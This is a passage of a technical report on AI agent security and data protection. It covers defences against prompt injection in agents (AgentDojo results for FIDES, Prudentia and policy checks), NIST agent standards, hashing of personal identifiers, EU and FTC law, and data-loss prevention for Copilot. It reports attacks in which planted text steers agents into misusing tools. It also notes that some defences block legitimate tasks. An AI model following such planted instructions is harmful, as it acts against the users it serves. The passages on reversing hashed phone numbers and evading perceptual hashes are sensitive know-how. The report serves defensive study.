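Suresh and Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack, with 949 versions attacked through planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o did so through arguments that the policy had not marked as sensitive.

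These are good results under favourable conditions. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, whereas an office assistant gets requests that nobody has described in advance. They ran each test once and have not yet tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it. They also report that Progent, an earlier system, stopped about as many attacks but completed only 68% of the clean tasks, compared with 78% for theirs. The model wrote Progent's policies while it worked, so part of the difference is probably due to Suresh and Gao writing theirs carefully by hand.

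Automatic restriction tends to prevent more legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derives a plan from the user's request alone and flags calls outside it. This stopped about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. *AgentDyn* (2026) suggests that the problem is worse when the steps of a task change along the way. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but only 53% of AgentDyn's. GPT-4o completed far fewer AgentDyn tasks with any of the tested defences built around it than with no defence, largely because the defences blocked legitimate steps.

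A wrongly denied request can have lasting effects. Suresh and Gao's system gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. Every denied request cuts the score by 30%, and every normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One denial lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can send money again.

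How much of this protection an agent needs depends on how often it would follow planted text, and measurements of that rate vary widely. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against 500 crafted attacks in each of two agent designs. On average, 91% of the attacks succeeded in one design and 79% in the other. More capable models tended to do worse because they followed complex instructions better. In a pilot for *Least-Privilege Auditing*, by contrast, a newer agent encountered planted text in 20 runs and never followed it, but with so few runs, a true rate of up to about 14% could produce the same result. Attacks from a public benchmark may also be easier for a new model to resist than attacks written specifically for the test.

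### Tracking where data came from

Another design labels all data with its origin and its permitted readers, and lets ordinary software decide from the labels whether a tool call may run. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system of this kind called FIDES. It would handle the buyer's request like this:

1. The request comes from the buyer, so the agent starts in a trusted state.
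2. The software fetches the emails but stores their text under placeholder names. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, sees only the names.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the stored text and writes the summary. The software stores this under another name.
4. The planning model calls for the stored summary to go to the manager, and the software checks the call before running it.

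For a call that sends data d to a set of recipients R, the check is roughly

allow send(R, d) if the state is trusted or R ⊆ readers(d).

When the software combines data from several sources, only people who may read every source may read the combined data. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same intersection of permissions to fine-tuned models.

The stranger's sentence reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. The sentence can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty. If the planning model has to read the emails itself to decide what to do next, the state becomes untrusted, and from then on the software blocks mail to anyone who could not already read the data.

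Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows their own count of the planted instructions that succeeded, and the share of tasks each design completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
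| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, complete protection cut an ordinary agent's average task completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 percentage points of that loss. The stronger reasoning model o1 handled the placeholders better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Some losses will remain with any model, because many banking tasks consist of reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids.

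The zero results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, but a firm has no such list for its own files. If it labels a shared folder as trusted and a supplier can write to that folder, the checks will let the supplier's instructions through.

### Asking the user first

The software can ask the user to approve a blocked call instead of ending the task. Many products already rely on user approval. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that can run read-only tools without approval but asks before using others.

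People get used to approving an agent's requests. A user who approves 50 actions a day and sees one malicious request a year gives more than 10,000 approvals for each request she should refuse. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. Even an attentive user may lack the information to know she should refuse, as with the revenue figure disguised as a meeting date.

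Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, therefore rate an agent as better if it needs fewer approvals. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to strict designs, because an undefended agent gets its high score by taking actions that a careful firm would want someone to approve. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, since it asked only when a call failed the check. Prudentia, a version in which the planning model also knows the policy and can avoid forbidden steps, needed about 17. With no approvals at all, the agent that always asked completed 24% of the tasks, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%.

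Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of a single action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But that approval covers everything in the email, including an eleventh job that someone else added. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users always decide correctly and did not test real people, so their results show that users are interrupted less often but don't show that they make better decisions.

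The buyer's firm could sensibly start by limiting the agent's tools to those the task needs, then have software check where recipients and other sensitive arguments came from, and ask the buyer only about calls that fail the check. She would then get few enough requests to read them.

### US standards

NIST has begun work on official guidance for agents, but little of it is finished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing standards apply to agents inside an organization. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE (which gives running programs cryptographic identities) and the Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to connect models to tools and already relies on OAuth. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now.

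The concept paper consists largely of questions, some of them very hard. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer that combines data from many sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The centre is still collecting comments and has not yet published a draft project description or the practice guide that the project is supposed to produce.

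NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of systems. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* lists separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents that work together. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), as of August 2025 NIST planned to release a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026.

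On 20 October NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". When it was renamed, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an annotated outline from January, for predictive systems such as those that screen loan applications. It still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases.

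## Hashing personal identifiers

Permissions control who can read a customer's phone number. A firm can also replace the number before anyone can access it, so that a mistake in the permissions exposes less. Suppose the manufacturing firm sells spare parts to the public, recognizes its customers by phone number, and wants to train a model to predict what each customer will order next. The training data must show which orders came from the same person, but it doesn't need to include the phone number. Firms often use hashing to keep each person's orders linked while hiding who the person is.

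### Properties of a hash

A cryptographic hash function H turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Security engineers rely on four properties:

- The same input always gives the same output.
- Changing one digit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated.
- Given an output h, nobody can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = h except by guessing inputs and hashing them.
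- Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

Engineers use hashes as fingerprints of files, for instance to check that nobody has altered a training dataset. For personal identifiers, the properties that matter most are that equal inputs give equal outputs and that the input is hard to recover from the output. The first property weakens the second, because anyone who guesses a phone number can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash.

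*No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, a July 2024 staff statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives the example of a fictional phone number, 123-456-7890, whose hash is 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. Without the dashes, the same number would have a different hash. A firm therefore has to put all phone numbers into one format before hashing them, or it would count a customer who types her number in two ways as two customers.

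Product descriptions often confuse hashing with other techniques that hide identifiers. Encryption scrambles data so that a key holder can restore it. Tokenization replaces each identifier with a random code, called a token, and records the pair in a lookup table. (These tokens are unrelated to the ones that log a program in, or to the pieces of words that a language model reads.) Masking, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) defines it, replaces sensitive values with realistic false ones while keeping the overall distribution of values. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend masking for model training where possible. Anonymization is a result that any of these techniques may or may not achieve.

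| Technique | Who can reverse it | Can records still be joined? | What a model can still learn from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hashing | Anyone who can guess the input | Yes, even with another firm's tables | Which records concern the same person |
| Keyed hashing | The key holder, by guessing | Yes, among tables hashed with the same key | Which records concern the same person |
| Encryption | The key holder, directly | Only if equal inputs give equal outputs, which most modern schemes avoid | Usually nothing |
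| Tokenization | Anyone who can read the lookup table | Yes, if the firm reuses each person's code | Which records concern the same person |
| Masking | Nobody, if the firm keeps no list of replacements | Only if each person always gets the same false value | Typical formats and distributions |
| Anonymization | Nobody, by any means they are reasonably likely to use | Not person by person | Patterns across groups |

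### Guessing the input

A hash is hard to reverse only if an attacker can't list the likely inputs. A random 256-bit input has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. A ten-digit phone number has 10^10, and one high-end graphics card can compute roughly 10^10 common hashes a second. An attacker can therefore try every phone number in

10^10 numbers ÷ 10^10 hashes per second = 1 second.

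An attacker reverses a hashed phone number by searching through the possible inputs, so a longer hash does not help. The attacker also has to do this work only once. A table of every ten-digit number beside its SHA-256 hash takes up about 370 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive, and it reverses the phone numbers hashed by every firm that uses the same function and format.

Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, wrote in 2012 that reversing the hash of a Social Security number takes less time than getting a cup of coffee. In 2024, FTC staff said it takes seconds. Email addresses vary in length, which makes them harder to enumerate, but an attacker can start from lists of addresses exposed in earlier breaches.

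A company with many users may not need to guess the email addresses behind the hashes, because it can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. According to the complaint, Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used the information to target advertisements.

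Firms that store passwords use deliberately slow hash functions to make guessing harder. If each guess took a tenth of a second on one processor, 10^10 guesses would take about 32 years. But an attacker who rented 10,000 processors would finish in a little over a day. The firm would also have to spend a tenth of a second on every record it hashes. Slow hashing protects a good password much better than a phone number, because a good password comes from a far larger set of possibilities.

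### Salts and secret keys

A salt is a random value that the software adds to the input before hashing, so it computes H(salt, number). The firm stores the salt next to the hash because checking a number against the record requires it. Using a different salt for each record makes a ready-made table of hashes useless, and the attacker has to start again for every record. If the firm has 10 million records, reversing all of them takes up to 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, instead of one second.

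Even with random salts, an attacker with 1,000 graphics cards can reverse the whole table in less than three hours, and finding a single customer's number still takes only a second. Random salts suit passwords, which a server checks one account at a time, but here they give the same customer a different hash in every record, so the model can no longer tell which orders belong together. The firm could keep orders linked by using one salt for the whole table, but anyone who knew that salt could again reverse every hash in a second.

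A secret key solves more of the problem. The usual method is HMAC, which hashes the number m twice with a key K:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂, H(K₁, m)),

where K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from K. HMAC is a type of message authentication code, which the law firm Stibbe, in *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, describes as a stronger technique than a simple hash. An attacker without the key can still list all 10^10 phone numbers but can't compute what any of them would turn into. Guessing the key is hopeless if it consists of 256 random bits. If somebody chose eight lower-case letters instead, there are only about 2 × 10^11 possible keys. A customer who knows his own number and sees his own pseudonym could test them all in a couple of minutes.

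The manufacturing firm also needs to control access to the key. Anyone who holds it can recover any phone number from its hash in about a second, so the people who train the model should not have it. The firm could give the key to one small service that hashes numbers for everyone else, but anyone allowed to call the service could submit guesses and compare the results with the hashes in the data. At 100 requests a second, trying every phone number takes about three years, while checking whether 5,000 particular people are in the data takes less than a minute. Limiting each caller's requests helps against trying every number but does little against checking a short list.

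Changing the key also stops new orders from matching old ones unless the firm converts its old records again. Separate keys for separate purposes are easier to justify. If the sales and warranty tables are hashed with different keys, an analyst who holds both tables cannot join them on the pseudonym, and the firm can decide case by case whether anyone needs to.

### What a key does not hide

A keyed hash still gives equal outputs for equal inputs, which is the reason for using it. An observer can therefore count how often each value occurs. If the firm hashes the country column as well, and 70% of the rows share one value, that value almost certainly stands for the firm's home country. A customer who orders brake parts 400 times a year is probably a garage, and the sales staff may know which one.

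The pseudonym also links everything known about one person in a single record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. A single order for a common filter could be any customer's, but sixty orders over five years, with dates and delivery districts, probably match only one customer.

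Other columns can identify people without any history. In a city of a million adults spread evenly over 80 years of birth and 100 postal districts, there are 2 × 29,200 × 100, or about 5.8 million, possible combinations of sex, full date of birth and district. About 84% of the adults would have a combination nobody else shares. With only the year of birth, there are 16,000 combinations, each shared by about 62 people. Removing the day and month of birth protects these people's privacy more than a better hash of their phone numbers would.

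Someone can single out a person without learning their name. The EDPB describes an advertising company that receives pseudonyms derived from the settings of visitors' devices, but no names, email addresses or network addresses. The company uses these pseudonyms to follow people across websites and choose their advertisements. The board considers these people identifiable to the company because it can distinguish each of them and treat them differently.

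The FTC reached a similar conclusion about Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through the network addresses of their phones. Nomi hashed each address before storing it, and the FTC called the result "a persistent unique identifier".

### Customer IDs in training tables

Hashing works well for the firm's order-prediction model. Such a model typically learns a short list of numbers for each customer and uses the customer's ID only to find that list. A keyed hash works as well as a phone number for this purpose, provided each phone number always gets the same hash. Replacing the IDs should therefore cause almost no loss of accuracy, unlike differentially private training.

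Hashing lowers accuracy if the model was using information in the original identifier. For example, it destroys the rough location given by an area code and the order of joining given by customer numbers assigned in sequence. Before hashing, the firm can copy the useful part into a separate column, with values such as "north-west" or "customer since 2019". But each new column makes a record easier to recognize, so the firm should add only those that measurably improve the predictions.

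Engineers sometimes shorten hashes to save space, which can give two customers the same hash and merge their records. With n customers and b-bit hashes, the expected number of pairs that share a hash is about n² / 2^(b+1). For 10 million customers, this gives about 11,600 pairs with 32-bit hashes and far less than one with 64-bit hashes. The 32-bit collisions would barely change a recommendation model's average accuracy, but roughly 23,000 people would get recommendations based partly on a stranger's orders.

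Many models do not need an ID. The firm can use the pseudonym to join the tables, calculate facts such as "orders in the past year", and delete the pseudonym column before training. A language model that memorizes a training record then cannot output the phone number or its hash. Deleting the column matters most for plain hashes, which an outsider could reverse in a second.

### Names in free text

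The firm also wants to fine-tune a language model on its archive of customer messages so that the model can draft replies. One message reads, "Maria Keller's brother Tom will collect the Phillips screwdrivers from the Leeds depot on Friday." Text like this presents two difficulties that do not arise in a table, where a column heading shows which values are phone numbers.

Hashing a name removes too much of its meaning for a language model. Training enables the model to recognize Maria and Tom as first names and to address a letter to either. If a firm replaces each name with a 64-character hash, the model receives dozens of meaningless fragments and may garble one when copying the hash into a reply.

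Short labels such as "CUSTOMER_1" and "RELATIVE_1" keep the roles clear and let the model follow who did what. Masking replaces each real name with a false one, such as "Anna Brown" for Maria Keller, so the text stays natural, but a reader can no longer tell a false name from a real one that the software missed.

Labels also work for questions that a firm sends to an outside vendor's model:

1. Software on the firm's side finds the names in the question and in any retrieved documents.
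2. It replaces each with a label and records the pairs in a lookup table.
3. The vendor's model receives the labelled text and writes an answer with the same labels.
4. The firm's software puts the real names back before the employee sees the answer.

The vendor never receives the names the software found. The employee may get a worse answer when the name mattered, for example if she asked how to pronounce it.

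The other difficulty is finding the names. A detector for phone numbers can search for ten digits in a row, but names have no fixed form, so a detector for them can make mistakes. If it mistakes "Phillips" for a person's name, the model is trained on text about "CUSTOMER_2 screwdrivers" and becomes less useful to a firm that sells tools. If it misses a nickname or a misspelling, the name stays in the training data.

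Even a low error rate leaves many names in a large archive. A detector that finds 99% of names would miss 5,000 in an archive of 100,000 messages with five names each. If the misses were independent, a customer whose name appears 20 times would have an 18% chance of being missed at least once. With a detector that finds 95%, the chance would be 64%.

If the firm uses the same pseudonym for a customer throughout the archive, one missed name can identify that customer in every message. For example, if a message contains both "CUSTOMER_1" and the overlooked signature "M. Keller", a reader can attach the name to every other message with that label. The firm can limit the damage by starting new labels in each conversation. This prevents the model from linking a customer's conversations, but drafting a reply rarely requires that link.

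A name detector's misses are unlikely to be independent. A detector that doesn't recognize an unusual surname will probably overlook it every time, so people with rare or foreign names get less protection than the average suggests. A model is also more likely to memorize a name that the detector leaves in the data many times. A firm that tests a detector should therefore count how many people the detector exposes as well as how many names it misses.

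Text can identify someone without naming them. The EDPB points out that a description such as "the one with the northern accent" can be enough. A message about the woman who runs the bakery opposite the Leeds depot identifies her to anyone who knows the street, but searching the message for a list of names would not detect this. The EDPB expects AI, and especially AI agents, to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, including combining public sources. It offers no measurements, but current agents can plausibly find the bakery's owner in minutes.

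### What the law counts as anonymous

FTC staff consider data anonymous only if it "can never be associated back to a person", and they warn companies not to claim that hashing achieves this. The warning is not a rule. It focuses on deceptive privacy claims, so a company that hashes phone numbers and describes this accurately is in a better position than one that calls the result anonymous. The staff do not discuss secret keys, but their objection to persistent identifiers would also apply to keyed hashes, since these can be used to track one person over time.

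The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) adopted guidelines on pseudonymization for public consultation. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the board stated that data remains personal if someone could attribute it to an individual with additional information.

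The board nevertheless recommends pseudonymization as a safeguard. According to Mondaq's *EDPB release pseudonymization guidelines to enhance GDPR compliance*, a firm first replaces identifiers using lookup tables or cryptographic algorithms such as message authentication codes, then stores the information needed to reverse the replacement separately. In an example from the EDPB (2025), the quality-control division of a company that runs a medical advice app sees only pseudonymized records. If a patient has received wrong advice, the division sends the pseudonym and a message to another team, which can look up the patient.

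In September 2025 the EU's highest court decided a case about the legal status of pseudonymized data held by someone without the lookup information. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymized, to the auditing firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters. A lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

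The EDPS won the appeal, but the reasoning also helped companies that receive pseudonymized data. The Court of Justice of the EU explained in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such data is not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymization prevents a recipient from identifying anybody, the data is not personal for that recipient.

The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte was a recipient of their data, because the court judges that duty at the time of collection and from the point of view of the organization collecting the data. The court ruled under the privacy regulation for EU institutions and sent the case back to the lower court. The EDPB now applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR.

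The recipient must actually be unable to identify people from the data. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the judgment requires that Deloitte could neither reverse the pseudonymization nor identify the people concerned by other means, such as cross-checking other information. A plainly hashed phone number can hardly meet this condition, since the recipient can reverse it in a second. A keyed hash can meet it if the sender keeps the key and the other columns do not reveal people's identities.

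The EDPB worked out the consequences in its draft of 7 July 2026, which was open for comment until 30 October. It asks whether the likelihood of identification is insignificant for each organization concerned, a more lenient test than the FTC staff's "never". Pseudonyms that anyone can easily reverse fail at once. For less obvious cases, the EDPB proposes three criteria, and data that meets all of them counts as anonymous:

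- No record isolation: no combination of values in the data belongs to just one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No inference: nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular person that depends on the data and could affect that person's rights or interests.

Data that fails one of the criteria needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous. The third criterion also covers models trained on the data, because a prompt about a person may reveal something new about them. One test is to compare what can be inferred about that person with and without their records in the original data, which could mean training a large model twice.

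Under the draft, if the manufacturing firm sends keyed hashes to a vendor that trains a model on the firm's instructions, the data stays personal for the vendor, even if the vendor could never identify a customer. The EDPB reasons that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. A research institute that receives the same table and decides for itself how to use it can assess whether the data is personal based on its own ability to identify customers.

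The institute can't rely on a promise not to identify anyone, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on identification as equal to a legal one. The data also counts as personal if the institute is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who could identify the customers. If a thief publishes the key, data that was anonymous for the institute may become personal again.

It is less clear how far the draft's broad idea of identification reaches. The advertising company in the EDPB's example could identify people because its pseudonyms let it treat each of them differently. Almost any pseudonym that stands for one person could in principle allow this. An institute that studies average buying habits does not seem to identify people in this sense, but a company that returns a separate prediction for each hashed customer probably does.

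On the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) applied a similar approach to training data that companies collect from the internet. The board suggests that developers filter the text after collecting it and, where feasible, anonymize or pseudonymize it. Web pages are mostly free text, so a developer who follows this advice faces the same detection errors as the firm with its message archive, but on a much larger scale.

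EU lawmakers may still change the underlying law. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) the member states' negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization. The law will not change until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

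## Blocking and admitting data, software and models by rule

A hash hides whose record it is, but the rest of the record still reaches the model. Data blocking keeps specified data from entering or leaving an AI system. Firms usually buy it as data-loss prevention (DLP), software that inspects files, messages and prompts and blocks any that break a rule.

Rules for blocking and admitting data are useful even where ordinary permissions are in place, because those permissions can be too broad. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) say the problem is how much employees have permission to see.

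### Filters and labels

The most precise rules apply to tables. Suppose the manufacturing firm's US branch sells parts on credit and keeps its customers' Social Security numbers. A row filter adds a condition to every query, so a clerk in the Ohio office, or an assistant working for her, gets only the Ohio customers. A column filter removes a field, such as Social Security numbers, for everyone outside the credit department. Neither filter helps if someone has typed a customer's Social Security number into the "notes" column or exported the table to a spreadsheet.

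Sensitivity labels can cover files like that spreadsheet. A label is a tag, such as "Internal" or "Highly Confidential", that the software stores with a file or email. The label's name has no effect by itself. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) advises administrators to check which uses of the file the label permits and whether any rule for Copilot reads the label.

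Under such a rule, Copilot ignores the contents of a labelled file but may still list the file among its citations, according to Microsoft. A citation to a file named "Closure of the Leeds depot" would therefore reveal the closure. The rule also skips calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025, and changes to it can take four hours to reach users. The rule used to miss files on the user's own computer, because the software looked up each label through the file's cloud address. An update to close that gap was due to reach all customers by the end of June 2026, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

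New documents also need labels. Since July 2026, a file that Copilot creates inherits the highest label among its sources. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) demonstrates this with a report on an invented company takeover. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA and partner agencies likewise recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. These rules, like ADEPT's similar one, can make even a harmless meeting notice confidential.

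Unlabelled files are a bigger gap. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive unlabelled files and emails out of the answers of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, with release estimated for January 2027.

### The Copilot label fault

Label rules can also fail on correctly labeled files. In January 2026, a fault let Copilot Chat summarize confidential emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite firms' rules against it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

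Microsoft told ITPro that the fault concerned emails users had written themselves and stored in desktop Outlook. This slightly understates the fault. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot presumably read whole threads in those folders, including other people's messages.

Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to accept because the label rule had failed. The harm was probably small when a user only read a summary of her own mail, but it could be greater if she pasted the summary, without its label, into a document for other people.

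After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Running the same test before release would have exposed the fault, since sent emails are normally saved in Sent Items.

### One customer record, several checks

Text that an employee types or pastes into a prompt has no label, so software has to examine the words themselves. Suppose a credit clerk asks the assistant for a polite payment reminder and pastes in "Oscar Ward, 02-12-1998, 219-09-9999", an invented record from Microsoft's documentation with a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number. In a system that ran every kind of check, the request would go like this:

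1. The column filter let her copy the number, because she works in the credit department.
2. The label rule finds nothing, even if she copied the record from a labelled file.
3. A pattern detector searches for text in the format of a Social Security number and finds one. Depending on the rule, Copilot refuses to answer, or it answers from internal files without sending anything to a web search.
4. An exact-match check hashes the number and compares it with the hashes of the firm's real customer records. After finding a match, it looks nearby for "Oscar", "Ward" and the date of birth, and each one it finds raises its confidence.
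5. A document fingerprint compares the prompt with the wording of the firm's blank credit form. The prompt contains none of that wording, so there is no match.

The exact-match check causes far fewer false alarms than the pattern detector. If the firm's part numbers were random nine-digit numbers in the same format, the pattern detector would stop all of them, while the exact-match check would stop 50,000 in a billion, or one in 20,000.

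Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* explains that a firm using the feature uploads only salted hashes of its records, up to 100 million rows, and so does not share the data even with Microsoft. Whether the data stays private depends on who holds the salt, since anyone with both the salt and the hashes could recover numbers in the records by guessing.

Small changes to the request defeat the checks, and the clerk need not intend any harm:

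| What the clerk submits | Pattern detector | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| The record as pasted | Match | Match |
| A part number in the same format | False alarm | Almost never a match |
| "Oscar Ward, born in February 1998, is three months behind" | No match | No match |
| A screenshot of the record | Nothing to read | Nothing to read |

The reworded sentence still reveals to the model who owes the firm money. The exact-match check misses it because the check starts only after a pattern detector finds the main field, here the Social Security number, so it never looks up the name.

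Copilot's own prompt rule checks only typed text, not uploaded files, so it would block one typed number but let through a spreadsheet with all 50,000. Firms may also think they are better protected than they are, because Microsoft supplies its default prompt rule in simulation mode, which logs violations without stopping them.

Document fingerprints are better suited to attachments, in systems that can read them. The administrator uploads a blank form, and the software looks for files with the same wording. Exact matching misses a file if even one word has changed, and Microsoft warns that a new footer or a newer file format can also prevent a match. With partial matching, the administrator chooses how much of the text must match, between 30% and 90%. A low setting catches more altered forms, but also more unrelated documents that use similar phrases. Microsoft acknowledges that, at any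 setting, the software misses password-protected files and files that contain only images.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

Software that reads the text in images could catch the screenshot. For drawings and photographs, firms can compare the images themselves. A cryptographic hash is little use for this, since changing a single pixel gives an unrelated hash. A perceptual hash is a short code computed so that similar-looking images get similar codes. If r is a known image, q is a new one, f computes the hash and s measures how similar two hashes are, the software reports a match when

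s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

An exact hash practically never matches a different file, but it misses every altered copy. A perceptual hash catches many altered copies but sometimes matches an unrelated image, and lowering τ increases both the copies caught and the false matches. A perceptual hash might also match the clerk's screenshot to the credit screen, but it could hardly distinguish one customer's record from another's, because the records look almost identical on that screen.

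Ordinary edits can defeat a perceptual hash. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ, Facebook's image hash, and found that cropping less than 5% of a picture broke the match. Storing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions helped only with a looser threshold, which brings more false matches. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that Microsoft's PhotoDNA almost always matched an image after compression but almost never after rotation.

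Deliberate evasion is harder to stop, though defences are improving. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight newer hashes that rely on neural networks. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could alter an image imperceptibly and escape the match 98.6% of the time on average. Their defence cut this to 11.8%. It first imperceptibly alters each image before publication, so that later copies are harder to push below the matching threshold. When somebody uploads an image, the software compares many slightly noisy versions of the upload and the original, then takes the majority result. The first step can't protect images already in circulation.

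### Staff who go around the block

All these checks cover only the systems a firm controls. A sensitivity label does not stop an employee from uploading a file to ChatGPT or Gemini, as a Microsoft employee confirmed (Microsoft, 2026). If the label encrypts the file, however, the chatbot cannot read it. A separate rule on the employee's computer can block the upload, and since early 2026 Microsoft's business browser has also been able to block file uploads to consumer AI services. None of these measures stops an employee from photographing the screen with her own phone.

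In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office professionals had used tools they believed their employer forbade, and some used personal devices to hide it, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* reports that more than half had received informal guidance or feedback telling them to stop, and that 88% had shared work-related information with public AI tools.

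Other surveys give lower figures. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a report in which 27% of government professionals used tools their organization had not sanctioned. In Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees, up to a third used AI without IT oversight, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The surveys measure different behavior, since using a forbidden tool once is not the same as regularly using one that nobody has reviewed.

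Employees seem to use unapproved AI tools partly because the approved ones are missing or poor. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. Three quarters of those who used unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive data with them, and 57% said their managers knew. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft, found that 63% of employees considered it acceptable to use AI without oversight if no approved option existed.

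None of these surveys followed the same staff before and after a block, so they don't show how much chatbot use a block would prevent and how much it would only hide from the firm. Still, a firm that blocks the popular chatbots without offering a good alternative should expect some of its data to leave through employees' personal phones.

### Admitting only approved data

To block harmful material by rule, a firm has to describe all of it. The firm can instead list what it has approved and refuse everything else. This approach suits training data, models and programs better than conversation.

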